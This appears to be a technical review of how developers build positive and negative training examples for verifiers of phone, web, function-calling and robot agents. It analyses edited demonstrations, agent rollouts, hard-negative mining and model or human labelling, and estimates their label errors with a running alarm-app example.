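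A second model removes unsuitable rewritten actions. Its decisions matched the consensus of human judges 76.6% of the time, so a fair number of doubtful examples probably remain. The finished set contains 32,000 examples of error analysis, covering both recorded and rewritten actions. It is small compared with the 730,000 examples in *GUI-Actor*, but a model had to read the screen and write an explanation for each one.

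### The right action at the wrong time

An action can also be wrong because it comes too early or too late. Wu and colleagues noticed that agents often overlook small changes on the screen, such as a text field becoming active, and they imitate this mistake in three ways.

| Edit | In the alarm task | When the edited action would be fine |
|---|---|---|
| Type before clicking the field | Type "6:00" at step 2 | The app has already selected the field |
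| Repeat a click | Click "Sat" again after step 4 | The control needs several taps, such as an arrow that adds one hour |
| Add a scroll | Scroll the form when it can't move any further | The page continues and the agent needs something further down |

Many search pages open with the search field selected and the keyboard showing. A person may still click the field out of habit, which adds an unnecessary click to the demonstration. If the rule creates a negative example by moving the typing ahead of that click, it labels the better action as incorrect.

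Repeated clicks vary more in their effects. A second click on "Sat" deselects Saturday, which makes the alarm setting wrong, while a second click on the time field does nothing. Clicking "Save" closes the form, so a second click at the same position lands on the list of alarms and could switch another alarm off. Wu's team limit the rule to "eligible" clicks, which could exclude controls such as the hour arrow.

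When a phone is slow and a click doesn't register, clicking again is correct. Recordings of people completing tasks contain few such failures, so most repeated clicks in the verifier's training data are labeled as mistakes.

These edits teach the verifier to judge whether an action comes at the right step, which wrong-element examples rarely require. Typing "6:00" is correct at step 3 but incorrect at step 2, even though the instruction is the same and the screen is nearly the same. To tell the two apart, the verifier has to read the action history or check whether the time field is selected.

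### Stopping too early or too late

Wu and colleagues create premature stops by cutting a demonstration short and adding a stop action. The alarm demonstration can yield five premature stops, one in place of each recorded action.

Some incorrect actions are much easier to recognise than others. Stopping at the list of alarms before doing anything is obviously wrong, but stopping at step 5 is a subtler mistake because the form shows the right day and time and only the click on "Save" is missing.

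The rule assumes that the task needs every remaining step. This is usually reasonable, but a demonstrator might save the alarm and then return to the home screen before ending the recording. An agent that stops right after saving has completed the task, but the rule would still mark its stop as premature.

Wu's team creates late stops by adding redundant actions after the end of a successful demonstration. This rule gives very different actions the same label. After the alarm is saved, pressing Home is harmless, while clicking "+" again starts creating a second alarm. Both are incorrect if a correct action must advance the task, but only the second could annoy the user.

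Xiao and colleagues use related edits to train their verifier to judge whole runs. They treat "task complete" as an action, so the verifier judges a run by deciding whether that action is appropriate on the final screen. For negative examples, they end a successful run early, add unnecessary steps after completion, or replace part of the run with actions from another task in the same app.

A rule that creates negative examples by adding steps after completion can label a successful run as a failure. Suppose the agent saves an alarm for 6 on Saturday, looks at the Timer tab for no reason and then declares the task complete. The alarm will still ring on time, but the rule counts the run as a failure. That label is defensible if the verifier should encourage efficient behaviour, but misleading if it has to report whether the task succeeded.

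Replacing part of the run is meant to imitate an agent that has misunderstood the goal. In the alarm task, the developer could replace steps 4 and 5 with two steps from a recording of someone deleting the 7 o'clock alarm. This assumes that steps for one task don't help with another, which is wrong when tasks overlap. Nearly every task in a clock app, for example, begins by opening the same few screens.

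The join between the original and borrowed actions may also reveal the edit. If the screenshots are copied with the borrowed actions, the list of alarms may suddenly change and the phone's clock may jump by several hours. If the original screenshots stay in place, they no longer follow from the actions. Either way, a verifier could learn to spot the inconsistency without understanding the goal, which wouldn't help with a real agent, whose screens always follow from its actions. The verifier built by Xiao's team sees only the five most recent screenshots and receives earlier steps as text, which would hide some of these joins but not the ones near the end.

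### Putting the agent on an unexpected screen

Agents make some of their worst errors after an initial mistake, when they carry on as if they were still on the right screen. A successful demonstration rarely shows such a screen, so Wu and colleagues borrow one from a different recording:

1. Take a correct step and search the other recordings for screens that look very similar.
2. Choose one of the matches at random and take the step that follows it.
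3. Insert that step into the original task, as if the agent had gone there by mistake.
4. Count every action other than Back as incorrect.

For step 1 of the alarm task, the search might find a screen where another person opened the Timer tab from their list of alarms. The edited example then shows the Timer screen while the task is still to add an alarm. Under the rule, the correct action is Back, but clicking the Alarm tab would also return to the list. In some apps, clicking the tab would be better because pressing Back on a main tab closes the app.

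The search can also return a screen that isn't a mistake. Many people who record tasks in a clock app will add an alarm, so the step after a matching list may well be a click on "+". The rule would then insert a new-alarm form, which is where the agent should be, and mark a click on the time field as incorrect. The developer would have to exclude recordings that take the same step or rely on a later filter to remove these cases.

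Dai and colleagues use a version in which the corrective action depends on the mistake. After a wrong click it may be to press Back, but after typing the wrong text it is to clear the field. They pair the corrective action with each of the other actions available on the screen.

A wrong label at one step can lead to another at the next. If "Sat" is labeled incorrect at step 2 because the recording has the time field there, the form with Saturday selected is then treated as an error screen. The verifier learns to undo a correct choice. If the undo action is Back, it also discards the new alarm.

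There are many more wrong screens than right ones, since every incorrect action at every step can lead to one. Dai's team found that training on too many of these examples made the agent press Back repeatedly. An editing rule can easily teach a simple habit like this when all its examples have the same answer. The team sampled the wrong screens to keep these pairs to about 2.5% of the training set, or roughly 2,750 of 110,000.

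### Changing the result of an action

A verifier that judges an action afterwards needs examples in which the result is wrong. Qian works with groups of three: the screenshot before the action, the action, and the screenshot after it. Groups from successful runs are positive examples. The negative ones come from four sources:

- **A different action.** Both screenshots stay, but a random action from the same recording replaces the real one. The alarm list turns into the new-alarm form, and the example attributes this to a click on "Save".
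- **A different result.** The action stays, but the screenshot after it comes from another recording.
- **No result.** The two screenshots are almost identical, as if the action had done nothing.
- **A failed run.** The example comes from the part of an unsuccessful run after it appears to have gone off course. This is the only source that isn't an edit or a selection of matching screenshots.

Swapping the action assumes that the new one couldn't have caused the same change. This fails when a recording contains similar actions, such as five scrolls down a long page, since any of them could have caused it. Swapping the result for a screenshot from another recording often brings in a different app, so a click on "+" in the clock might appear to open a shopping cart. The "incorrect" label is almost certainly right, but the mistake is much cruder than pressing the wrong button in the same app.

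The rule for missing results has a more serious problem with small changes. Qian uses pairs of screenshots whose structural similarity index is above 0.98, where identical images score 1. If the "Sat" button is 110 by 110 pixels on a 1080 by 2400 screen, it covers 0.47% of the screen. Even if the similarity fell to zero within the button and the rest of the screen stayed the same, the average would be about 0.995, still above the cutoff.

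A successful click on "Sat" would therefore count as an action that did nothing. Under the same assumption, the average would fall below 0.98 only if the change covered more than 2% of the screen, or a square about 228 pixels on each side. Checkboxes, switches and counters are usually smaller. Qian lists subtle changes, such as a counter going from 3 to 4, among the verifier's weaknesses, but attributes this weakness to the model that reads the images. A deliberate wait can also leave the screen unchanged without being a mistake.

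The finished set has about 202,000 examples, of which roughly 124,000 are negative, or 1.6 for each positive. The edit also determines what kind of error the verifier should report, such as a wrong target or an action that has no effect. Qian compared these error types with 500 manual annotations and found 81.4% agreement.

That figure measures agreement on the type of outcome, not the accuracy of the labels "correct" and "incorrect". If the rule assigns "page error" and a person chooses "wrong target", they disagree about the type, but both types mean the action was a mistake. Since "success" is also one of the types, any dispute over whether the action worked counts as a disagreement too. Such disputes therefore make up at most 18.6% of the 500 cases, and probably less.

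### Errors that leave the screen unchanged

*Don't Act Blindly* trains a phone agent to check its previous action before choosing the next one. Its failure examples change both the action and the result. The developers take the screen from before a recorded action, tell the agent that it has already acted, and leave the screen unchanged. The agent should notice that the expected change didn't occur and then recover.

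GPT-4o writes the failed action and the effect the agent supposedly expected. The developers specify five categories and how often each should appear. The examples in the table are invented and all refer to step 4 of the alarm task, where the right action is to click "Sat".

| Category | Share | Example | Would the screen stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate offset | 30% | Click slightly beside "Sat" | Only if nothing there responds |
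| Wrong action type | 25% | Press and hold "Sat" | Depends on the app |
| Wrong target | 20% | Click "Sun" | No, Sunday becomes selected |
| Timing error | 15% | Wait when a click is needed | Usually |
| Click on an empty area | 10% | Click the background | Usually |

The last column shows a mismatch in the method. All the synthetic failures leave the screen unchanged, which suits the last two categories, but these make up only a quarter of the examples. Clicking the wrong target generally changes the screen. If an agent selects Sunday by mistake, the form changes, but the corresponding training example shows it unchanged.

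*Don't Act Blindly* acknowledges that its robustness tests leave out unintended navigation, partial changes and crashes. It defends the assumption by arguing that ineffective actions are common on real phones. The examples are realistic for those actions. But for the 20% with a wrong target, and part of the 55% with an offset or a wrong action type, the result isn't realistic even if the description of the error is.

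The training set has 70% successful steps and 30% failures. The screen is unchanged in every failure, so an agent could learn that any visible change means success. The description of the expected effect should discourage this, since a screen can change in a way that contradicts the description, but none of the synthetic failures include such a change.

### How the rules determine the mix of errors

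Most developers combine several edits, and the number of examples each edit can produce depends little on how often agents make the corresponding mistake. For example, the alarm demonstration has four clicks, each on a screen with 29 wrong elements, which gives 116 negatives. The 2 by 2 grid allows at most four per screen, or 16 in all. Both cases have five possible early stops.

| Wrong elements used | Wrong clicks | Early stops | Early stops as a share of both |
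|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 116 | 5 | 4% |
| At most one per grid cell | 16 | 5 | 24% |
| One per click | 4 | 5 | 56% |

Early stops can therefore appear rare or appear to be the most common error, even with the same demonstration. None of these shares comes from watching an agent. The shares also depend on the app, since a screen with 60 elements would roughly double the number in the first row and leave the others unchanged.

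Dai and colleagues' action lists have the same imbalance. "Task complete" is an available action on every screen, so the lists include an early stop at each step without a separate rule. But each step has about 50 pairs, so early stops make up only about 2% of them.

Using the grid doesn't necessarily make the remaining wrong clicks more plausible. If the elements are spread evenly, it removes obvious and tempting mistakes at the same rate. It also removes mislabelled correct actions at that rate. For example, clicking "Sat" at step 2 is valid, but it is one of the 116 negatives if the developer uses every element. With about seven candidates per cell, the grid has roughly a 1 in 7 chance of selecting it, but there are also only about a seventh as many negatives, so the expected share of wrong labels from this source stays just under 1%.

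None of the rules in this count changes the typed text. Moving clicks and adding stops can't produce a mistake like typing "7:00" at step 3, which would make the alarm an hour late. A developer could write a rule that alters numbers and names, and would then have to decide how many of those examples to include.

The finished datasets differ in size and composition. For Xiao and colleagues, the table gives the initial dataset, from before their agent began exploring.

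| Source | What supplies the negatives | All examples | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GUI-Actor* | Moved clicks | 730,000 | 365,000 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Edited runs, agents' attempts and other wrong actions that fooled an early verifier | 458,000 | About 254,000 |
| Wu and colleagues | Moved clicks, bad timing, wrong stops and unexpected screens | 313,427 | 150,667 |
| Qian | Swapped actions or results, unchanged screens and failed runs | 202,000 | About 124,000 |
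| Dai and colleagues | Every other available action | 110,000 pairs | One per pair |

Wu's team have 0.93 negatives for every positive, far fewer than their rules could produce. The alarm demonstration has five correct actions and allows 16 wrong clicks and five early stops, not counting repeated clicks or borrowed screens. They must have left out most of the possible edits, and their choice of which to keep determined the mix of errors. They report how many negatives came from each of their seven source datasets, with AndroidControl supplying about a third, but not how many represent each kind of error, so readers can't tell whether the verifier was trained mostly on misplaced clicks or on a balanced range of mistakes.

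### Filtering edited examples with GPT-4o

Wu and colleagues add a last check that can remove some bad labels. They ask GPT-4o to explain why each action is correct or incorrect, so that the verifier can learn from the reasons as well as the labels. For a negative example, they give GPT-4o the history, the edited action, the category of error and its cause. If GPT-4o's judgement still contradicts the label, they discard the example.

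This check should catch some of the failures described above. If a search field is already selected, GPT-4o may classify typing as correct because the keyboard is visible in the screenshot, even though the rule labelled it premature. The check needs no extra annotators, and the team already planned to generate the explanations.

Like the similar filter that Wanyan and colleagues used, this one may discard real errors that GPT-4o misses. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't describe the discarded examples, but GPT-4o's test results make it plausible. On 738 actions that people had labelled, half of them incorrect, GPT-4o judged 62.2% correctly and had an F1 of 67.4%. These figures imply that it accepted about 78% of the correct actions and 54% of the incorrect ones.

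Suppose a rule produces 1,000 negatives, of which 100 are really valid actions, and GPT-4o judges them without any hints at those same rates:

| | Before the filter | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 900 | 486 | 414 |
| Valid actions with the wrong label | 100 | 78 | 22 |
| Share with the wrong label | 10% | | 5% |

The filter would halve the share of wrong labels, but it would also remove more than half of the real errors.

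The losses are probably smaller in practice, because GPT-4o is told which error the rule was meant to create. If the prompt states that the agent clicked the wrong element, GPT-4o can look for the difference and is less likely to miss it. But the same hint makes GPT-4o a weaker check on the labels. If the prompt states that typing was premature, GPT-4o may justify that label even when the field was ready.

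Developers could measure both effects by having people examine a few hundred discarded negatives. If most turned out to be valid actions, the filter would be correctly removing them. If most were real errors, they could be restored with the human labels in place of GPT-4o's.

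## Collecting an agent's own attempts and labelling them

A developer can show an agent each recorded screen from a demonstration and ask what it would do next, instead of editing the demonstration. The proposed action never runs on a device. A rule, a model or a person labels it, and if the label is "incorrect", the action becomes a rollout negative.

Wang and colleagues chose this method because they consider edited mistakes too artificial, whether these are random clicks, steps spliced in from other tasks or runs cut short. They argue that real agents fail in more varied ways, so a verifier trained on such edits doesn't learn to judge the mistakes it will encounter. At step 4 of the alarm task, for example, an agent might click "Sun" instead of "Sat", or click "Save" because it overlooked the missing day.

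The objection is weaker for runs cut short, since agents sometimes stop too early. Negatives collected from an agent's own attempts can also miss some kinds of mistakes. The eight action types that Wang's team list don't include stopping, so their negatives probably contain no premature stops.

### GAIA's two rounds

Wang's team built GAIA's training data as follows:

1. Two agents, UI-TARS 1.0 and 1.5, propose actions on the training portions of AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey. They see the overall instruction but no hints for individual steps.
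2. A program compares each proposal with the reference action. Matches become positive examples and mismatches become negative ones.
3. The team balances the two classes, so that each makes up about half of the data.
4. They train a first verifier on these examples, starting from the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B.
5. The agents now propose eight actions per step, the verifier picks one, and the program labels the pick.
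6. The team balances the new examples, adds them to the old ones and trains a second verifier.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| First round, AndroidControl | 68,200 | 69,900 |
| First round, GUI-Odyssey | 65,400 | 66,800 |
| Added in the second round, AndroidControl | 15,100 | 14,000 |
| Added in the second round, GUI-Odyssey | 26,100 | 26,300 |
| Total | 174,800 | 177,000 |

Balancing probably removed correct actions from AndroidControl and incorrect ones from GUI-Odyssey. On the test portions, the two agents matched the reference action in 56% to 58% of AndroidControl steps and 33% to 43% of GUI-Odyssey steps. This assumes the training portions have similar match rates.

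GAIA takes both its positive and negative examples from the agents, so a verifier can't do well in training just by telling a person's actions from a model's. It could with Wanyan and colleagues' data, where the positives come from the demonstrations and the negatives from an agent.

In a sample of 300 negatives from the first round, 64% were clicks, 13% opened an app, 9% were swipes, 4% typed text and the remaining 10% were other actions. Clicks make up about the same share of all actions in AndroidControl, so the agents don't seem to be unusually bad at clicking. The 4% for typing is only about 12 examples, but at that rate the first round would contain about 5,500 typing mistakes, which rules that move clicks or add stops can't produce.

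Some of the second round's negatives are mismatches that the first verifier approved. Others arise when that verifier rejects all eight candidates and the system falls back on the first one. Training on these adds little, because the verifier already rejected them. Wang's team are therefore only partly right to describe the second round as exposing the verifier's worst blind spots.

The second round also contains few false rejections. A correct action that the verifier rejects enters the data only when it is the first candidate and the verifier also rejects the other seven. The new examples should therefore reduce missed errors more than false rejections.

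### Sampling 64 attempts per step

Sun and colleagues sample far more attempts to train their verifier, BBCritic. The first stage of training uses the other elements on the screen as negatives. In the second stage, Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposes 64 actions at each of 190,072 recorded steps, about 12 million in total, and a program discards those that match the reference action. This leaves about 25 negatives per step, or some 4.8 million overall.

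Many of these 25 may be near-copies of one another. In the team's tests, the same model matched the reference in 58% of AndroidControl steps and 47% of GUI-Odyssey steps. At those rates, 64 proposals would include 27 to 34 mismatches, which is close to the 25 kept, whereas removing duplicates would probably have left far fewer.

An agent's preferences make its mistakes realistic, but they also lead it to repeat valid alternatives, which makes a wrong label more damaging. At step 2 of the alarm task, clicking "Sat" is as good as the recorded click on the time field. Suppose the agent clicks the time field 39 times, "Sat" 15 times and something useless 10 times. The rule keeps the last two groups as negatives, so 15 of the 25 negatives (60%) are actually valid actions. If a developer instead used every other element on the screen as a negative, "Sat" would be only one of 29 negatives.

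Sun's team assume that a proposal that differs from the reference wouldn't advance the task. But in the sweater task from their own test set, BBBench, "Add to Cart" counts as progress, even though the training rule would label it a hard negative. Their ranking loss reduces the effect of such errors.

### Keeping the actions that fooled a verifier

Xiao and colleagues look for hard negatives more directly. They use AMEX, a phone dataset that describes what screen elements do, and have a language model turn these descriptions into actions. They also train an early verifier on an agent's attempts, labelled by rule, and use the negatives it wrongly accepts to train the next verifier. AMEX supplies 102,000 negatives and 68,000 positives, a higher ratio of negatives to positives than their other sources, possibly because of the mined examples.

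Selecting the negatives that a verifier accepts is a sensible way to find the errors it misses, if the labels are right. But this selection also collects valid actions that were mislabelled as incorrect, which the verifier was right to accept.

Let e be the share of negatives that are really valid actions. If the verifier accepts valid actions at rate a and real errors at rate b, then

share of hard negatives that are valid = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

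This share is larger than e whenever a is larger than b, as it is for any verifier that does better than chance. The table starts with 1,000 negatives, of which 100 are valid, and uses invented acceptance rates.

| Verifier | Valid actions accepted | Real errors accepted | Hard negatives kept | Share that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 430 | 16% |
| Better | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 260 | 31% |
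| Strong | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 135 | 67% |

As the verifier improves, a larger share of its apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. Repeating the procedure with a stronger verifier each time would therefore make the problem worse, unless someone corrects the labels along the way.

The formula treats the verifier's judgement as independent of the rule, but the first verifier learned from the rule's labels. It may therefore already reject the valid actions that the rule most often marks as wrong. Mining would then find the valid actions that it still accepts, and the next round would train it to reject those too.

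Wang's example of the two equivalent Back actions fits this pattern. The first verifier failed to pick the one the benchmark counted as correct, but the second picked it. This counts as an improvement, but a user wouldn't have noticed any difference.

Wanyan and colleagues' filter removes incorrect actions that GPT-4o judges correct, while hard-negative mining keeps incorrect actions that the verifier judges correct. If a developer used the same model for both steps, no negatives would be left.

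A better solution is to have people check the hard negatives. With the "better" verifier in the table, they would look at 260 examples instead of 1,000 and could still find 80 of the 100 wrong labels.

### The agent behind the mistakes

Sun and colleagues note that a weaker agent's rollouts supply easier negatives, while a stronger agent's supply negatives closer to the reference action. Those closer negatives are also more likely to be valid actions, so using a stronger agent can introduce more labelling errors.

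An agent's training data can also affect its mistakes. Xiao's team trained their first agent on a set of recordings, then had it attempt the tasks in those same recordings. It may have remembered many of the recorded actions, in which case its errors on those tasks would differ from its errors on unfamiliar ones.

The data also become outdated as agents improve. In desktop results compiled by Du and colleagues, UI-TARS-1.5-7B completes 27.5% of tasks. EvoCUA-8B, a newer agent of about the same size, completes 41.3% with half as many steps allowed. A verifier trained on the older agent's attempts has learned from many mistakes that the newer agent no longer makes.

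GAIA's second round doesn't solve this, because it samples the same two agents again. Xiao's team does retrain its agent between rounds, and over three rounds the agent's success rate on AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks, rose from 18.1% to 38.7%. But the examples collected during those rounds make up only 11% of the verifier's training data.

Some mistakes are common to many agents. GAIA's verifiers also helped GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, although neither had supplied any of the attempts. But these models are from roughly the same period as UI-TARS, so their results don't show how long the data remain useful.

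### What recorded screens leave out

When an agent attempts steps on recorded screens, its mistakes don't change the screens that follow. Suppose it clicks "Sun" at step 4 of the alarm task. The click becomes a negative example, and the agent moves on to the recorded screen for step 5, where Saturday is selected and the history contains only correct actions. The form with Sunday selected never appears, so the verifier isn't trained to judge actions that try to correct it.

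In real use, an agent often has to continue after a mistake. If it chooses correctly 60% of the time, independently at each step, it reaches the fifth step without a mistake in only 13% of runs (0.6⁴). But the recorded screens always give it a history without mistakes. GAIA's second round has the same limitation, and Wang's team plan to collect data online.

A live run shows what follows from a mistake, but screens the demonstrator never visited have no reference action. To work around this, Qian compares a failed run with the closest successful one and labels as incorrect the failed run's steps after the two seem to diverge.

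This rule is too crude for agents that try to recover. If an agent opens the Timer tab by mistake and then returns to the alarms, the rule can label the return as another error. It can also mark the start of a valid alternative route as incorrect if the run fails for some later reason. Labelling such steps well requires judging each one.

### Grades from a model

A model can judge a step without a reference action, so it can label live runs. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) had OpenAI's computer-use-preview agent attempt 1,326 tasks on live websites, 16 times each. GPT-4o discarded the runs it judged unsuccessful, which left 13,338 runs with about 267,000 steps. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, then graded every step from 0 to 10.

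o4-mini grades each step from 0 (an irreversible error or certain failure) to 10 (a clearly helpful action with no better option). It uses the recent screenshots and a close-up of the target to restate the action and assess whether it helps. It also proposes three alternatives, predicts their results, and lowers the grade if one is clearly better. The team counts grades above 5 as correct. Fewer than half of the steps met that standard, even though all these runs had passed GPT-4o's check.

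He and colleagues checked the grades by labelling 100 random steps themselves:

| | o4-mini accepts | o4-mini rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | 36 | 16 |
| People reject | 11 | 37 |

o4-mini and the human labellers agreed on 73% of the steps (Cohen's kappa 0.46). Of the 53 steps that o4-mini rejected, people accepted 16. About 30% of its negatives would therefore be mislabelled correct actions, though with so few steps the true share could plausibly be between 20% and 44%. The earlier estimate for a matching rule, based on a GPT-4.1 phone agent, was 23%. The tasks are too different to tell which method is more accurate, but a model clearly mislabels some correct actions too.

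Most of the disagreement concerned exploratory steps that weren't wrong, such as looking around a page before choosing. He et al. made the grading strict on purpose, because they wanted to train agents on clearly useful actions. Strict grading suits selecting good examples, but if a developer uses the rejected steps as negatives, the verifier learns to reject harmless exploration.

The grades were fairly stable. When the team had o4-mini grade 230 steps five times each, the median standard deviation was 0.49 points. This rules out much random variation, but a grader that always scores exploration too low would be just as stable.

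Grading each step separately is expensive, since a run can have up to 100 steps and each request includes screenshots. He and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, StepRM, on 200,000 of o4-mini's grades. It is cheaper to run but has presumably learned the same strictness. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026) uses fewer requests by having a model review a whole phone run at once and list the reasonable and unreasonable steps. Its "unreasonable" category includes redundant steps as well as errors, so it would also need sorting before being used to train a verifier that blocks mistakes.

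In their September 2026 pipeline, Du and colleagues also grade live runs. They argue that guidance written in advance no longer fits once the agent leaves the expected path, so their grader compares the screens before and after each action. It returns a score and advice on what to do and what to avoid. They train the grader on Kimi K3's judgements of an initial agent's runs, then freeze it while it grades another agent through 180 training updates. As that agent changes, its mistakes may become less like the ones the grader learned from.

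Wanyan and colleagues, who use GPT-4o to check labels from a rule, ended up with about 11,000 examples, about 6,000 of which include a written explanation. They hid the label from the models that wrote the explanations, because they feared the models would otherwise just justify it. They kept only explanations that reached the right verdict and suggested the right action. This is a stricter test than telling GPT-4o which error to look for, as Wu's team did with their edited examples.

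GPT-4o is still unreliable as a second check. It correctly judged 66% of 656 phone actions that people had labelled. Wanyan's team used manual labels for their test set of 1,188 actions.

### Labels from people

Half of the 52,000 human-labelled examples in *GUI-Shepherd* come from live runs in AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, and half come from single attempts on recorded AndroidControl screens. The live runs include the later stages of long tasks and the screens an agent reaches after a mistake, while the recorded screens cover a wider range of apps. Correct and incorrect actions are equally common.

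The team also used human judgement for the recorded half, although a matching rule was possible there. They found people more reliable than GPT-4o at deciding whether an action was correct. GPT-4o only wrote the explanations, and people spot-checked the finished data.

The main obstacle is time. If a person needs 30 seconds to read the task, study the screen and decide, the datasets would take this long to label once:

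| Examples | Actual labeller | Number | Hours for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GUI-Shepherd* | People | 52,000 | 430 |
| He and colleagues | o4-mini | 267,000 | 2,200 |
| Wang and colleagues, both rounds | Rule | 352,000 | 2,900 |
| Sun and colleagues, second-stage negatives | Rule | 4.8 million | 40,000 |

The last row amounts to about 20 years of full-time work, although removing duplicates could shorten it considerably. A large company could label GAIA's data, especially if people labelled only the mismatches, which would take about 1,500 hours. Having a second person check each label would double the time.

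## The same rules for function calls and robot movements

Developers use much the same rules to train verifiers for agents that call functions or move a robot arm instead of operating a screen. But they can often check the labels more thoroughly, because a function or a simulated robot is easier to test than a commercial phone app.

A function call consists of a function's name and its arguments. Suppose an agent can call `create_alarm`, which takes a time, a day and an optional vibration setting. For the alarm task, the reference call might be `create_alarm(time="6:00", day="Sat")`.

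The table shows how an agent could get this wrong. The examples are invented, but the shares come from FC-RewardBench, a test set of 1,500 pairs of correct and incorrect calls introduced in *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025).

| Mistake | Example | Share of incorrect calls |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | `time="7:00"` | 43% |
| Wrong function | `create_timer` | 27% |
| Wrong number of calls | Two alarms | 16% |
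| Missing argument | No day | 8% |
| Wrong type of value | A number where the function expects text | 3% |
| Invented argument | `volume="loud"` | 1% |
| Unreadable output | A missing bracket | 1% |
| Call when none was needed | An alarm for someone who only asked how alarms work | None |

Agents often make an unneeded call because one of the available functions looks relevant. In an example from *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a user asks about traffic laws in Texas, and the model calls a function that searches for lawsuits when it should not have called any function.

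### How ToolRM collects incorrect calls

Agarwal's team, at IBM, had 11 open-weight models attempt tasks from public datasets. The models may have seen these datasets before, so the team first replaced function and parameter names with random strings to keep the models from repeating remembered answers. As with GAIA, a program then compared each attempt with the reference, but here it discarded exact matches and kept one mismatch per request.

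This produced 180,000 pairs, and the team trained verifiers of three sizes to score the correct call in each pair higher. In best-of-32 selection, the largest verifier raised the average accuracy of a very small agent, Qwen3-0.6B, from 39.5% to 64.4% on five benchmarks, but stronger agents gained much less.

Those five benchmarks accept a call only if it exactly matches the reference, and the team labelled the training data the same way. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning the references' style. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) avoids this in its longer conversations by checking the results of the calls. On those conversations, the verifier raised Qwen3-8B's score from 26.4% to 31.5% but lowered Llama-xLAM-2-8B's from 67% to 61.6%.

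With Qwen3-1.7B as the agent, the verifier cut wrong values from 321 to 231 but raised unneeded calls from 185 to 210. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the verifier tends to favour making a call even when none fits. The training mix is a likely cause, because only 6% of the pairs involve requests that the agent couldn't answer with a call, while unneeded calls made up 25% of this agent's errors without the verifier. FC-RewardBench can't measure this problem because every request in it needs a call.

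FC-RewardBench may also be too easy. Almost half of its incorrect calls came from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Agarwal's team describe most of the errors as subtle, but Li, Tu and colleagues found them too trivial for strong verifiers. In *One Model to Critique Them All* (2025), they built a harder test from the mistakes of seven leading models.

### When a different call does the same thing

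Suppose the agent writes `create_alarm(day="sat", time="06:00", vibrate=true)`, and alarms vibrate by default. The phone sets the alarm the user wanted, but an exact comparison labels the call incorrect because of the lowercase "s", the extra zero and the extra argument.

Li, Tu and colleagues, whose verifier is also called ToolRM, use a less strict rule. If the function name is right, they divide the number of arguments with matching values by the number of distinct argument names across the two calls. They ignore capitalization, but "6:00" and "06:00" still count as different values.

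| Agent's call | Matching arguments | Distinct names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `day="sat", time="06:00", vibrate=true` | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| `day="Sat", time="7:00"` | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

The second call sets the alarm an hour late but gets the higher score. The team trains the verifier on pairs of attempts with different scores, so a pair like this would teach it to score the late alarm higher.

They have five models attempt each task and drop the task if no attempt fully matches the reference, since the task or the reference is then probably faulty. This also removes tasks that were too hard, and it keeps tasks where only some of the models chose a valid alternative to the reference.

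The finished set has 30,000 pairs. Despite the flaws in the rule, training on these pairs raised the best verifier's accuracy on the harder test from 57.6% to 71.9%. On the part of the test with BFCL's longer conversations, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 52.1%. The verifier had to pick the better answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%. The test's labels don't come from the matching rule, so the verifier must have learned more than the rule's quirks.

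Two functions can also do the same job. *ETOM* (2025) identifies 95 groups of interchangeable functions in one collection of tools. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) notes that if the training data for models that choose tools for a request accept only one combination of tools, equally good combinations become negatives.

A language model can correct some of these labels. *ToolLIFT* (2026) applies a strict rule first, then sends mismatches in dates and free text to a model. *PluginEval* (2026) also uses a model as judge but tells it to treat the reference as the only standard. That judge should accept "06:00", but it would probably reject a different function that sets the same alarm.

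Running both calls in a test copy of the clock and comparing the resulting alarms is more reliable, because it accounts for differences in format, default values and interchangeable functions. But this requires working functions, and many datasets contain only descriptions of them. Comparing the final state also doesn't show whether an exploratory call was useful, since a call such as listing the existing alarms changes nothing. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) labels such steps neutral and reports that language models struggle to distinguish them from errors.

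### Breaking robot demonstrations in a simulator

Developers rarely carry out the edited actions for screens to see whether they fail. With a simulated robot, a program can do this automatically.

Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, describe a failure detector trained on such edits. Their program, FailGen, starts from a successful simulated demonstration, which consists of keyframes, the main positions the arm passes through. It then introduces one of seven failures:

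| Failure | What FailGen changes |
|---|---|
| Incomplete grasp | The gripper never closes |
| Slip | The gripper opens soon after grasping the object |
| Wrong position | A keyframe moves along one axis |
| Wrong rotation | The gripper arrives at the wrong angle |
| Missing rotation | The gripper doesn't turn when it should |
| Wrong order | The arm carries a cube to a drawer before opening it |
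| Wrong object | The arm makes the same movements around another object |

FailGen tries each failure at every keyframe and uses the simulator's success check to find the changes that make the task fail. If the gripper moves slightly to one side but still picks up the cup, that change doesn't become a negative example.

The check confirms only that the edited script fails. After the changed keyframe, the arm continues with the rest of the script. A real robot might detect that it had missed the cup and try again, so the label "failed" is correct for the whole run but may be too strict for the changed movement alone.

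In *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026), the simulator produces finer labels, scoring each run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 based on which milestones the robot reached. People score real runs on the same scale, including failures they staged by guiding the arm by hand.

Duan's team produced 49,000 image-and-question pairs from 79 tasks. Their larger model correctly judged success or failure in 70.2% of cases from new tasks in the same simulator. On RoboFail, which shows real robots, it scored 64.3%, compared with 57.1% for GPT-4o given five examples.

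It scored 100% on 130 cases from a second simulator. Three other models scored below 3%, far less than the 50% a model would get on a balanced test by always giving the same answer. The test may therefore consist almost entirely of failures, in which case a model could score 100% by always reporting failure.

The RoboFail result also needs some caution. People steered the robots in those recordings, so the failures are real but staged. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports 80% for GPT-4o on RoboFail's movements, far above the 55.4% that Duan's team found without examples. The teams presented the images differently, which may explain the gap.

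### Editing recordings of real robots

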